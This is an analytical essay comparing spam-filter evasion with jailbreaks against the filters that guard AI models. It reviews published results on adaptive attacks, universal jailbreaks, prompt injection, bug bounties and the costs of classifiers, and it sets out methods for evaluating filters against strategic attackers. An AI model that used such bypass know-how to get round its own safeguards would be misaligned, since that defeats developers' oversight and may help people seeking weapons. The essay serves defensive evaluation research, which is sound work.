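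That is a large change in how people send mail, but it doesn't measure how much spam disappeared. Some of the drop must come from legitimate companies that started to authenticate their messages. Spammers can also authenticate mail from their own domains. The payroll fraud that Microsoft saw in June 2026 passed the standard checks, and the phishers whom Boulila and colleagues studied had usually registered their domains long in advance. Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, but the filter still has to judge whether to trust that domain. A criminal who takes over an established company's account also gets the company's good reputation.

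The rules also burden honest senders. A small club or a new shop has to set up the records correctly and may have no history that a filter could trust. Making a reputation harder to fake also makes a real one harder to build, which is the same trade-off that Milli and colleagues describe.

### Cutting off the payment

Some of the attacker's costs are unrelated to the filter. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the message to the sale, looking for the step spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected three months of spam, visited the advertised sites and bought goods from them to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled the payments for about 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study.

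A spammer who loses a domain can register another cheaply within minutes. A new merchant account takes days or weeks to set up, and few banks were willing to take spammers as customers. The researchers therefore proposed that the banks that issue buyers' cards refuse to pay these few merchant banks for this kind of sale, so that spammers would earn nothing even from messages that got past every filter.

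This defence adds no false alarms to the filter, but the filter's operator can't carry it out alone. It depends on banks and card companies, which might refuse some legitimate sales. Sellers can also look for new banks, so somebody has to keep making test purchases. It helps only against spam that sells something by card. A phisher who wants a password doesn't need a merchant account, and neither does a fraudster who redirects an employee's salary to a different bank account.

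## Do the filters that guard AI systems show the same pattern?

Companies that run large AI models train them to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Because this training is unreliable, several companies also place filters around the model. One filter may check the user's request, and another may read the answer as the model writes it and cut it off. A jailbreak is an input that gets forbidden help out of the model despite these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most forbidden requests in a field, much as one list of good words can get many different spam messages delivered.

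If an AI system refuses a request, the user can rephrase it and try again, as a spammer would. The user also gets better feedback than most spammers, because a refusal appears within seconds.

### Near zero, then above 90%

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, where text that the model reads contains instructions for it.

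Most of the 12 defences originally had attack success rates near zero. Their developers had typically tested them against a fixed collection of known attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated methods and an online contest with more than 500 participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks and 96% of the adapted ones.

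Four of the 12 defenses were separate filters. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful inputs did not look harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many more legitimate ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

These results probably overstate how easily an ordinary user could beat such filters. The automated attack received each filter's score as well as its decision, which also helped researchers against Chrome's phishing filter. Three of the four filters were small classifiers based on BERT, an early language model that Tang and Li tried as a spam filter. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much work it would take.

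### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has timed its own experts as they try to get past AI safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. With these jailbreaks, the model's answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

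But some systems had become much harder to beat. AISI tested the safeguards of two leading systems, released six months apart, against requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the safeguards of the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The expert was so fast on the first system because a publicly known method worked on it, while the second system required a new one. The fortyfold increase is therefore partly due to the lack of a ready-made method. If somebody published the new method, the next attacker might need only minutes, unless the company had already fixed the problem.

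Progress was also uneven. Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas, and AISI often found safeguards on other subjects much easier to get past. Simple, widely available methods still worked against some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to beat, and AISI concluded that the strength of the safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the company had put into them.

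### What Anthropic's filters cost

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published unusually detailed figures on what its filters block and on their drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution. For example, the list permits high-school chemistry but forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each subject, and programs translate and reword them to add variety. The filters learn from these samples. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list and generate new samples without first collecting and labelling real attacks.

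The researchers tested two versions in different ways:

| | Prototype | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test | About 183 active outside testers, more than 3,000 hours | Fixed set of jailbreak attempts, including new kinds |
| Result | No universal jailbreak found | Over 95% blocked, compared with 14% without the filters |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters |

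Testers of the prototype could earn up to $15,000 by getting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. When an answer had to be as detailed as one from the model without safeguards, the best tester got answers to six questions across all of that tester's reports.

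The test also found a software error, unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, that testing the classifier alone would have missed. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had detected harmful content, which made one report seem to contain a universal jailbreak.

The table's two columns describe different versions of the filter, so their results can't be combined. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to break it refused nearly half of all traffic, which would make it useless in practice. The version with an acceptable refusal rate was tested only against a fixed set of attacks. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and its false alarms were more noticeable on chemistry questions than the overall figure suggests.

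In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) filled this gap by having people attack versions with practical refusal rates. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack method got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the usual detail. Compute figures are relative to the older design.

| Filter | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost |
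| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, with separate checks of requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Reads each answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| The same, after a cheaper first check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Four of the 13 methods that worked on the older design were universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours to find. The prototype's clean record therefore did not carry over to a filter that people could use.

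The final version saves money by checking most traffic with only a very simple classifier. Like the spam filters of 2003, this classifier adds up weights, but it applies them to numbers the model already computed while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra computation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the two scores together determine whether the system refuses. The first check can raise many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges it passes on ends in a refusal.

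The saving is large and well measured, but it is less certain that the final version is harder to beat. At the older design's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. The questions and the payment rules also changed between some rounds of testing.

Roughly 1,736 hours of testing found one vulnerability in the final version, which took 30 hours to find and wasn't universal. But paid testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak is limited evidence that none exists. They also found none in the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

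### What developers report now

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and test results. Recent cards show that companies still trade false alarms against misses. Published in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the company chose a "temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" for cybersecurity while it works to reduce false alarms. Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

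A filter can redirect a request instead of refusing it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the system sends most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. When the filter flags an honest programmer's request by mistake, the programmer gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic also plans to give more verified security professionals broader access to the new model, and biologists whose work the filters hinder can apply to a similar programme.

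These filters have to catch the malicious requests that the model itself doesn't refuse. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on computer tasks without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

A filter can also raise fewer alarms without becoming more accurate. The filters on Claude Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than those on the more capable Claude Fable, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 5*. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that allows the model to analyse source code.

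OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed, instead of 2.4. That would be a real improvement, but 12 attempts is not many. The calculation leaves out the separate filters around the model, which would make an attack harder, and the attacker's ability to learn from each refusal, which would make it easier.

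Such gains don't always last. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card as saying that OpenAI adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". A company therefore can't assume that a new model resists jailbreaks at least as well as the last one. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI repeated the jailbreaks found in earlier tests, which shows whether known weaknesses have come back, and also ran new automated attacks, which are needed to find new weaknesses.

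### Where the comparison with spam holds

Getting past a spam filter or an AI system's filter takes a lot of effort the first time but can take little after that, because people can share a universal jailbreak just as they share phishing kits.

Harmful requests are also rare, as intrusions were in Axelsson's example. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of a million exchanges, and ten of the million are serious attempts to get help with a weapon. Even if the filter catches all ten, 490 of its 500 refusals are false alarms. This is one reason companies can't simply make their filters as strict as Anthropic's prototype.

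### Where it breaks down

A company that runs its own model has more control over its users than a mail provider has over outside senders. It can see an account's earlier requests, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk, and Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists access controls and offline monitoring alongside its real-time filters. Bans make repeated attempts harder, although attackers can open new accounts.

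None of this works for open-weight models, which anyone can download. UK AISI points out that users can switch off the filters around such a model and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and that the developer can't fix copies that people already have. A phisher with a copy of Chrome's filter could study it in private but still had to get past it in the victim's browser, whereas someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards entirely.

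AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still worthwhile because they give governments and others time to prepare before dangerous abilities spread. Those abilities will probably reach poorly guarded models eventually, because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year.

A single success against an AI system's filter may also do far more harm than one against a spam filter. A spammer needs many deliveries to make money, so a mail provider that blocks a new campaign within an hour prevents most of the loss. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need the AI system's answers only once, so a fix the next day would protect only against later users.

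But those answers also have to be useful. Spam succeeds if the recipient reads it and buys something. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice can carry out a dangerous scientific project only if the model gives correct and detailed answers to most of their questions, and that the novice usually can't tell whether an answer is correct. A novice who gets past the filter may therefore not know whether the attempt succeeded, whereas a spammer can check a test account to see whether a message arrived.

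Getting past a filter can also make the AI's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a difficult multiple-choice science test, on which it normally scored 74%. Its score fell to 32% and 49% under two methods of the kind that had beaten the older filters. They worried about the gap between those two scores because it suggested that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

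Sharma and colleagues also made a rough model of a project with many steps. They took the best tester's six answers out of ten as a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at every step is then

0.6ᴺ

for N steps, which is 0.6% for ten steps and 0.004% for twenty. They call the model illustrative, and it assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption, because a method that works at one step will probably work at the next. In that case the chance of completing all the steps is much higher than the formula suggests, which is why both Anthropic studies concentrate on universal jailbreaks and not on single harmful answers.

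## How should a filter that faces strategic users be tested?

Developers still need a static test, even though an attacker may get past a filter that does well in one. It is the easiest way to find out that a filter performs badly even when nobody is trying to evade it, and it measures false alarms, which attacking the filter does not. After that, somebody has to attack the filter, and the operator has to keep measuring its performance once it is in use.

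### Train on the past, test on the future

Developers often test a filter by cross-validation. They split a collection at random into, for example, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested on every part. If the collection spans several years, the filter trains on files that are newer than many of the test files. This helps it a lot with malware, which comes in families of closely related programs. After a random split, almost every family in the test data also has members in the training data, whereas in real use new families keep appearing.

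In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) tested two published malware detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. Under cross-validation, the detectors' F1 scores were 0.91 and 0.83. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

They propose three rules for such tests. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malware and the legitimate apps must come from the same period, because otherwise a filter can do well by telling old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, since a larger share raises precision even if the filter is no better. When malware made up 90% of both the training and the test apps, MaMaDroid's score under cross-validation rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

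The rules also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three detectors, up to 0.99, in a test where 86% of the apps were malware. Under the rules, it had the lowest average score over the two years after training, 0.32, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.64 for a neural network. Drebin did better than the network in the first few months, so an operator who retrains often might prefer Drebin.

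This ranking reversed in *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study that used 259,230 apps and tested the detectors on the four years after 2014. Drebin's score fell from 0.85 to 0.47 and the neural network's from 0.84 to 0.36. Both detectors used a reduced set of features, which may partly explain the reversal. The study also found less change over time in Windows and PDF malware, so developers can't assume that another filter would lose as much as these did.

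Even a test in order of time, like Cormack and Lynam's archived mail, contains no responses to the filter under test.

### Errors that almost everyone makes

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common errors. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data did not properly represent the real problem, and 73% used information in training that a real filter would not have had, such as data from the future. More than half described the attacker inadequately, tested only in the laboratory, or used unsuitable measures of performance. The papers discussed only 22% of these errors. The 30 papers were chosen as examples, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

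Researchers often end up with legitimate apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app markets, which can inflate test results. In one experiment, Arp and colleagues trained a classifier on Drebin's features with such a mixture, and it caught 96.4% of the malware. When the malware also came from Google Play, it caught 84.6%. Accuracy fell much less, from 99.4% to 98.0%. In the mixed collection, one of the five strongest signs of a legitimate app was the web address of Google Play, so the classifier had partly learned where apps came from.

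Filters built on language models are subject to further testing problems. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine types of error in each. Developers train these models on much of the public internet, which may include the test data. When Evertz and colleagues included 20% of the test data in a model's additional training, its F1 score rose by 0.08 to 0.11. A long input may also be cut off before the model processes all of it. About 49% of the vulnerable program functions they examined were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit, so a model with that limit may miss a flaw because it is in the part that was cut. And because providers change models without changing their names, a tester has to record the exact version.

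### No misses in 3,000 tests

A filter that catches every harmful message in a test could still have a miss rate above zero. With a miss rate of p, about 3/p random tries give a 95% chance of at least one miss. So if n independent tests produce no misses, the tester can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a certain complication.

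To show that a filter misses less than 0.1% of harmful messages, a tester needs to run it on 3,000 harmful messages and find no misses. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, collecting that many from ordinary traffic means checking about three million messages. The harmful messages also have to be independent. If they are 100 copies each from 30 campaigns, and the filter treats all copies of a message alike, the test covers only 30 cases and can show only that the miss rate is below about 10%.

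The rule of three holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as those in the test. Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network on two spheres, and it made no errors on 20 million random points. By the rule, its error rate on such points was below 0.15 in a million, but they still found errors by searching for them.

### Describing the attacker

To test how a filter holds up under attack, a tester has to define the attack. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) ask testers to specify the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can change. The attacker's knowledge can include the training data, the features, the type of model, its weights, and any answers the filter gives. For a filter that faces probing, the tester should also specify how many probes the attacker can send.

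A spam filter might be tested against an attacker who wants to deliver an advertisement with a working link to at least half of the recipients. They know roughly which features the filter uses but not the weights, and they can see where it puts messages sent to their own test accounts. They can change the text and the link, but not the age of the domain they send from. They have a week, $500 and a limit of 10,000 test messages.

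If a test's description of the attacker leaves out how many messages they can send, "the filter resisted our attack" could refer to ten messages or ten million. Testers who don't state the attacker's goal may count a message as a successful attack even if no customer could read it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, also recommends assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works.

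### Detection against attack strength

Once the attacker is defined, the tester can gradually strengthen the attack and plot how much the filter still catches. Biggio and colleagues did this for eight spam filters, training them on the first 10,000 messages in a public email collection and testing them on the next 10,000. All eight filters add up word weights. Four were support vector machines and four used logistic regression, with word lists of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words.

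The simulated spammer knew every weight and could add or disguise up to n words in each message. If xᵢ is 1 when word i is present and 0 when it isn't, and wᵢ is the word's weight, the spammer looks for the altered message x′ that solves

minimise Σᵢ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n

The solution is to go through the words in descending order of absolute weight, adding those that count as legitimate and disguising those that count as spam, until n changes have been made.

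In the static test (n = 0), the eight filters did about equally well, so a developer could have picked any of them. Their results differed once the spammer started changing words, and the logistic regression filter with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength. This is consistent with Li and Vorobeychik's finding that a short word list leaves spammers more substitutes. All the spam got through once the spammer had changed 30 to 50 words, depending on the filter.

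Biggio and colleagues drew a similar curve for poisoning. They compared two settings of a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags the rest. The setting that fits the training data closely did slightly better without an attack, but it fell behind when attack samples made up only about 1% of the training data. The other setting's performance hardly changed until attack samples made up more than 30%.

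Layers of defence need the same test, because faking one layer can be enough to get past them all. In a third experiment, a login system that checked both a face and a fingerprint wrongly accepted 0.1% of impostors, but about 70% when they had a perfect copy of the fingerprint alone. Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a perfect copy may be too pessimistic.

Each curve covers one kind of attack. The spam curve also measures how many words have to change, not how many queries an attacker without the weights would need to find those words. Lowd and Meek's experiment measured both, and the number of queries is usually more useful to an operator who worries about probing.

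### The attack has to fit the filter

A low attack success curve may only mean that the attack was weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier go wrong. Nearly all the developers had tested their defences with attacks that were meant to be adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen, at least in part, using only known techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied and confirmed the results.

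The developers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence. In other cases they had designed a new attack but aimed it at the wrong target. One image defence first classifies a picture, for instance as a cat, and then has a separate cat detector check the answer. The developers' attack tried to fool all the other detectors as well, although only the one for the chosen answer matters. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong answer at a time and attacked only its detector. The share of attacked images that the defence handled correctly fell from 30% to 11%.

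Another defence hides random parts of each image before classifying it. Under the original attack, which didn't properly allow for the randomness, the classifier was still right 35% of the time. An attack that averaged over 40 random versions at each step cut this to 15%. A spammer who repeats each query to average out a filter's random answers is using much the same method.

Tramèr and colleagues point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. A weak filter can therefore pass a test that uses a fixed set of attacks, just as it can pass one that uses a fixed set of messages. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem with defences for language models. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. That is less certain now that UK AISI has an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, but such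 a tool still has to work against the particular filter being tested.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified. If the developers then change the filter, they need to test the new version with a new attack. Lowd and Meek did not do this for their retrained spam filters, nor did Miao and colleagues for their retrained phishing filter.

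### Counting the attacker's effort

Tests of language models usually report how many attacks succeed within a fixed number of tries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that this ignores differences in how much computing each try takes, and gives the same score to a model that provides forbidden help on the first try and one that does so on the tenth. They propose plotting the share of successful attacks against the computing the attacker has used, including any extra models that help with the attack. The plot then shows how much computing it takes for half of the attacks to succeed.

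One study compared a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had received extra safety training. Under one method of attack, the success rate reached 50% at an average of 31 trillion operations per request for the original model and 45 trillion for the safety-trained version. Within ten tries, the success rates were 98% and 75%, respectively. But at very small computing budgets, the original was harder to attack. Under another method, which requires access to the model's weights, the safety-trained version was easier to attack at every budget.

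Making a model bigger also helped much more against some attacks than others. In another family of models, going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computing needed for a compute-heavy attack by 20, but for a lighter one by only 2.8. The lighter attack still succeeded 94% of the time within ten tries. Attackers can choose their method, so the working attack that needs the least computing matters most.

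The approach has limits, several of which Ehghaghi and colleagues mention. They tried three families of attack, none adapted to a specific defence, and used an automated judge to decide which attacks had succeeded. They stopped at ten tries and tested only small models that anyone can download.

Computation may also be the wrong resource to measure. With the methods that needed less of it, a full run of 200 requests took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Increasing that by half would deter nobody. Someone attacking a filter on another company's servers is more likely to run short of accounts, time or skill, and a tester can put any of these on the horizontal axis instead of computation.

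### Where two filters change places

In an invented example, filter A misses 0.1% of harmful messages in a static test and filter B misses 1%, with equal false alarms. An attacker can't reuse these misses, because a small change to the message gets it caught. But each filter also has a hidden weakness that, once found, lets the attacker get every message through. Each test message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing A's weakness and a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing B's.

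If m is the miss rate in the static test, h is the chance per query of finding the weakness, and q is the number of queries, then the expected share of the attacker's messages that pass is

1 − (1 − m)(1 − h)^q

| Queries | Filter A | Filter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.09% | 1.10% |
| 1,000 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 64% |

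The two shares are equal when

q = log [(1 − m_A) / (1 − m_B)] / log [(1 − h_B) / (1 − h_A)] ≈ 100.5

so A is the better filter for up to 100 queries and B is better from the 101st on. A static test can't reveal this, however large it is, because it measures m and tells the tester nothing about h.

To estimate h, a tester has to send queries as an attacker would and record how many it takes to find something reusable. If 30,000 queries find nothing, then by the rule of three, h is probably below 1 in 10,000 for that method of searching. An attacker who learns from each answer has a better chance with every query, so for a search like Lowd and Meek's, the real curve would rise more steeply than the table shows.

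### Measuring a filter in use

Tests before launch depend on guesses about who will attack. Once the filter is running, the operator can measure what gets through.

Meta and YouTube both publish estimates of the share of views that go to content that breaks their rules. Meta calls this figure prevalence, and YouTube calls it the violative view rate. Both companies sample views and have reviewers check the content. This catches harmful content that no filter flagged and no user reported, which a block rate leaves out. It also gives more weight to misses that many people see. Suppose a filter blocks 999 of 1,000 harmful videos. Each blocked video would have had ten views, and the one it misses gets a million. The filter has blocked 99.9% of the videos but prevented only about 1% of the views.

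Samples of views measure rare harms poorly. If 0.1% of views are harmful, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 harmful views, but chance could easily make it 4 or 17. A fraud aimed at a few hundred people would probably not appear in the sample. A disguise that fools the filter can also fool reviewers. A mail provider also can't simply have its staff read a random sample of private mail.

Operators can also measure how long they take to close a new gap, counting from the first message that got through it until the filter blocks such messages, because the attacker can use the gap for that whole time. An average over known cases is too optimistic because it leaves out gaps that nobody has noticed. To account for those, operators can have testers use a gap that the filter's staff don't know about and time how long the staff take to find and close it.

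In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who find a way past its filter. This brings in more methods than one team would think of, and the hours successful testers spent show roughly how much effort a bypass takes. An unclaimed reward is weaker evidence of how hard the filter is to bypass, as Cunningham and colleagues' programme showed. Somebody may have found a bypass and kept it secret, or the reward may have been too small for the best testers to try.

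### What if the testers were just not good enough?

A successful attack proves that a filter has a weakness, but a failed attack may only mean that the testers weren't skilled enough to find one. More attempts by the same team don't rule this out, because 100,000 queries from one team are not 100,000 independent tests. If 20 equally skilled testers work separately and all fail, we can be 95% confident only that no more than about 14% of similar testers would succeed. That estimate doesn't apply to more skilled attackers.

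In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) describe a way to check whether an attack is a good test of a defended classifier. They copy the classifier and replace only the last layer of its neural network, training the new layer so that at least one permitted change to each input is certain to alter the answer. This plants a weakness that the attack should find. They then run the original attack on the copy. They also try random changes to see how hard the weakness is to find.

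Zimmermann and colleagues applied this check to thirteen published defences, and in eleven cases the developers' own attack failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failed check means that the developers' test gives no reason to trust the defence, though the defence may still be good. Passing doesn't prove that a defence is safe, because its real weakness may be harder to find than the planted one.

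A mail provider could do something similar by planting 20 secret good words in a copy of its filter and asking testers to find them within the agreed budget. If the testers find 15, they would probably find most real good words of the same strength. If they find none, their failure against the real filter is very weak evidence that it resists attack.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends some simpler checks as well. An attack should succeed more often when it is allowed to change more of the input, and the classifier should do no better than guessing when the changes are very large. If an attack still fails when it is allowed to change everything, the attack is broken. Tramèr and colleagues were fairly confident in their result of 11% partly because doubling the number of steps and adding ten fresh starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

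### Does the worst case exaggerate the risk?

Most phishers and spammers don't search a filter systematically, so a test by experts with full knowledge of the filter can greatly overstate the ordinary risk. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs the attacker less than they gain. But Arp and colleagues advise testers to give the attacker full knowledge where possible, because a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy.

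A curve that starts at no queries and runs up to a generous budget serves both purposes. The operator can then ask how many attackers reach each part of it. In the invented example, suppose that a share s of all harmful messages comes from senders who have made 10,000 queries, and the rest from senders who have made none. Filter A misses fewer messages overall as long as

(1 − s) × 0.1% + s × 63.3% < (1 − s) × 1% + s × 10.4%

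which is true if s is below about 1.7%. If the determined senders make only 1,000 queries each, A remains the better choice until they account for about 11% of harmful messages. An operator whose attackers are nearly all careless would be right to choose the filter that did better in the static test.

The share s has to include everyone who uses the result of a search, not just those who ran it. One developer who makes 10,000 queries and sells the answer in a phishing kit can push s past 1.7% within days. Counting messages also treats every miss as equally harmful. If an attacker needs to succeed only once, as when seeking help with a weapon, the operator should choose a filter by its results at the high-budget end of the curve, even if hardly any attackers have that budget.
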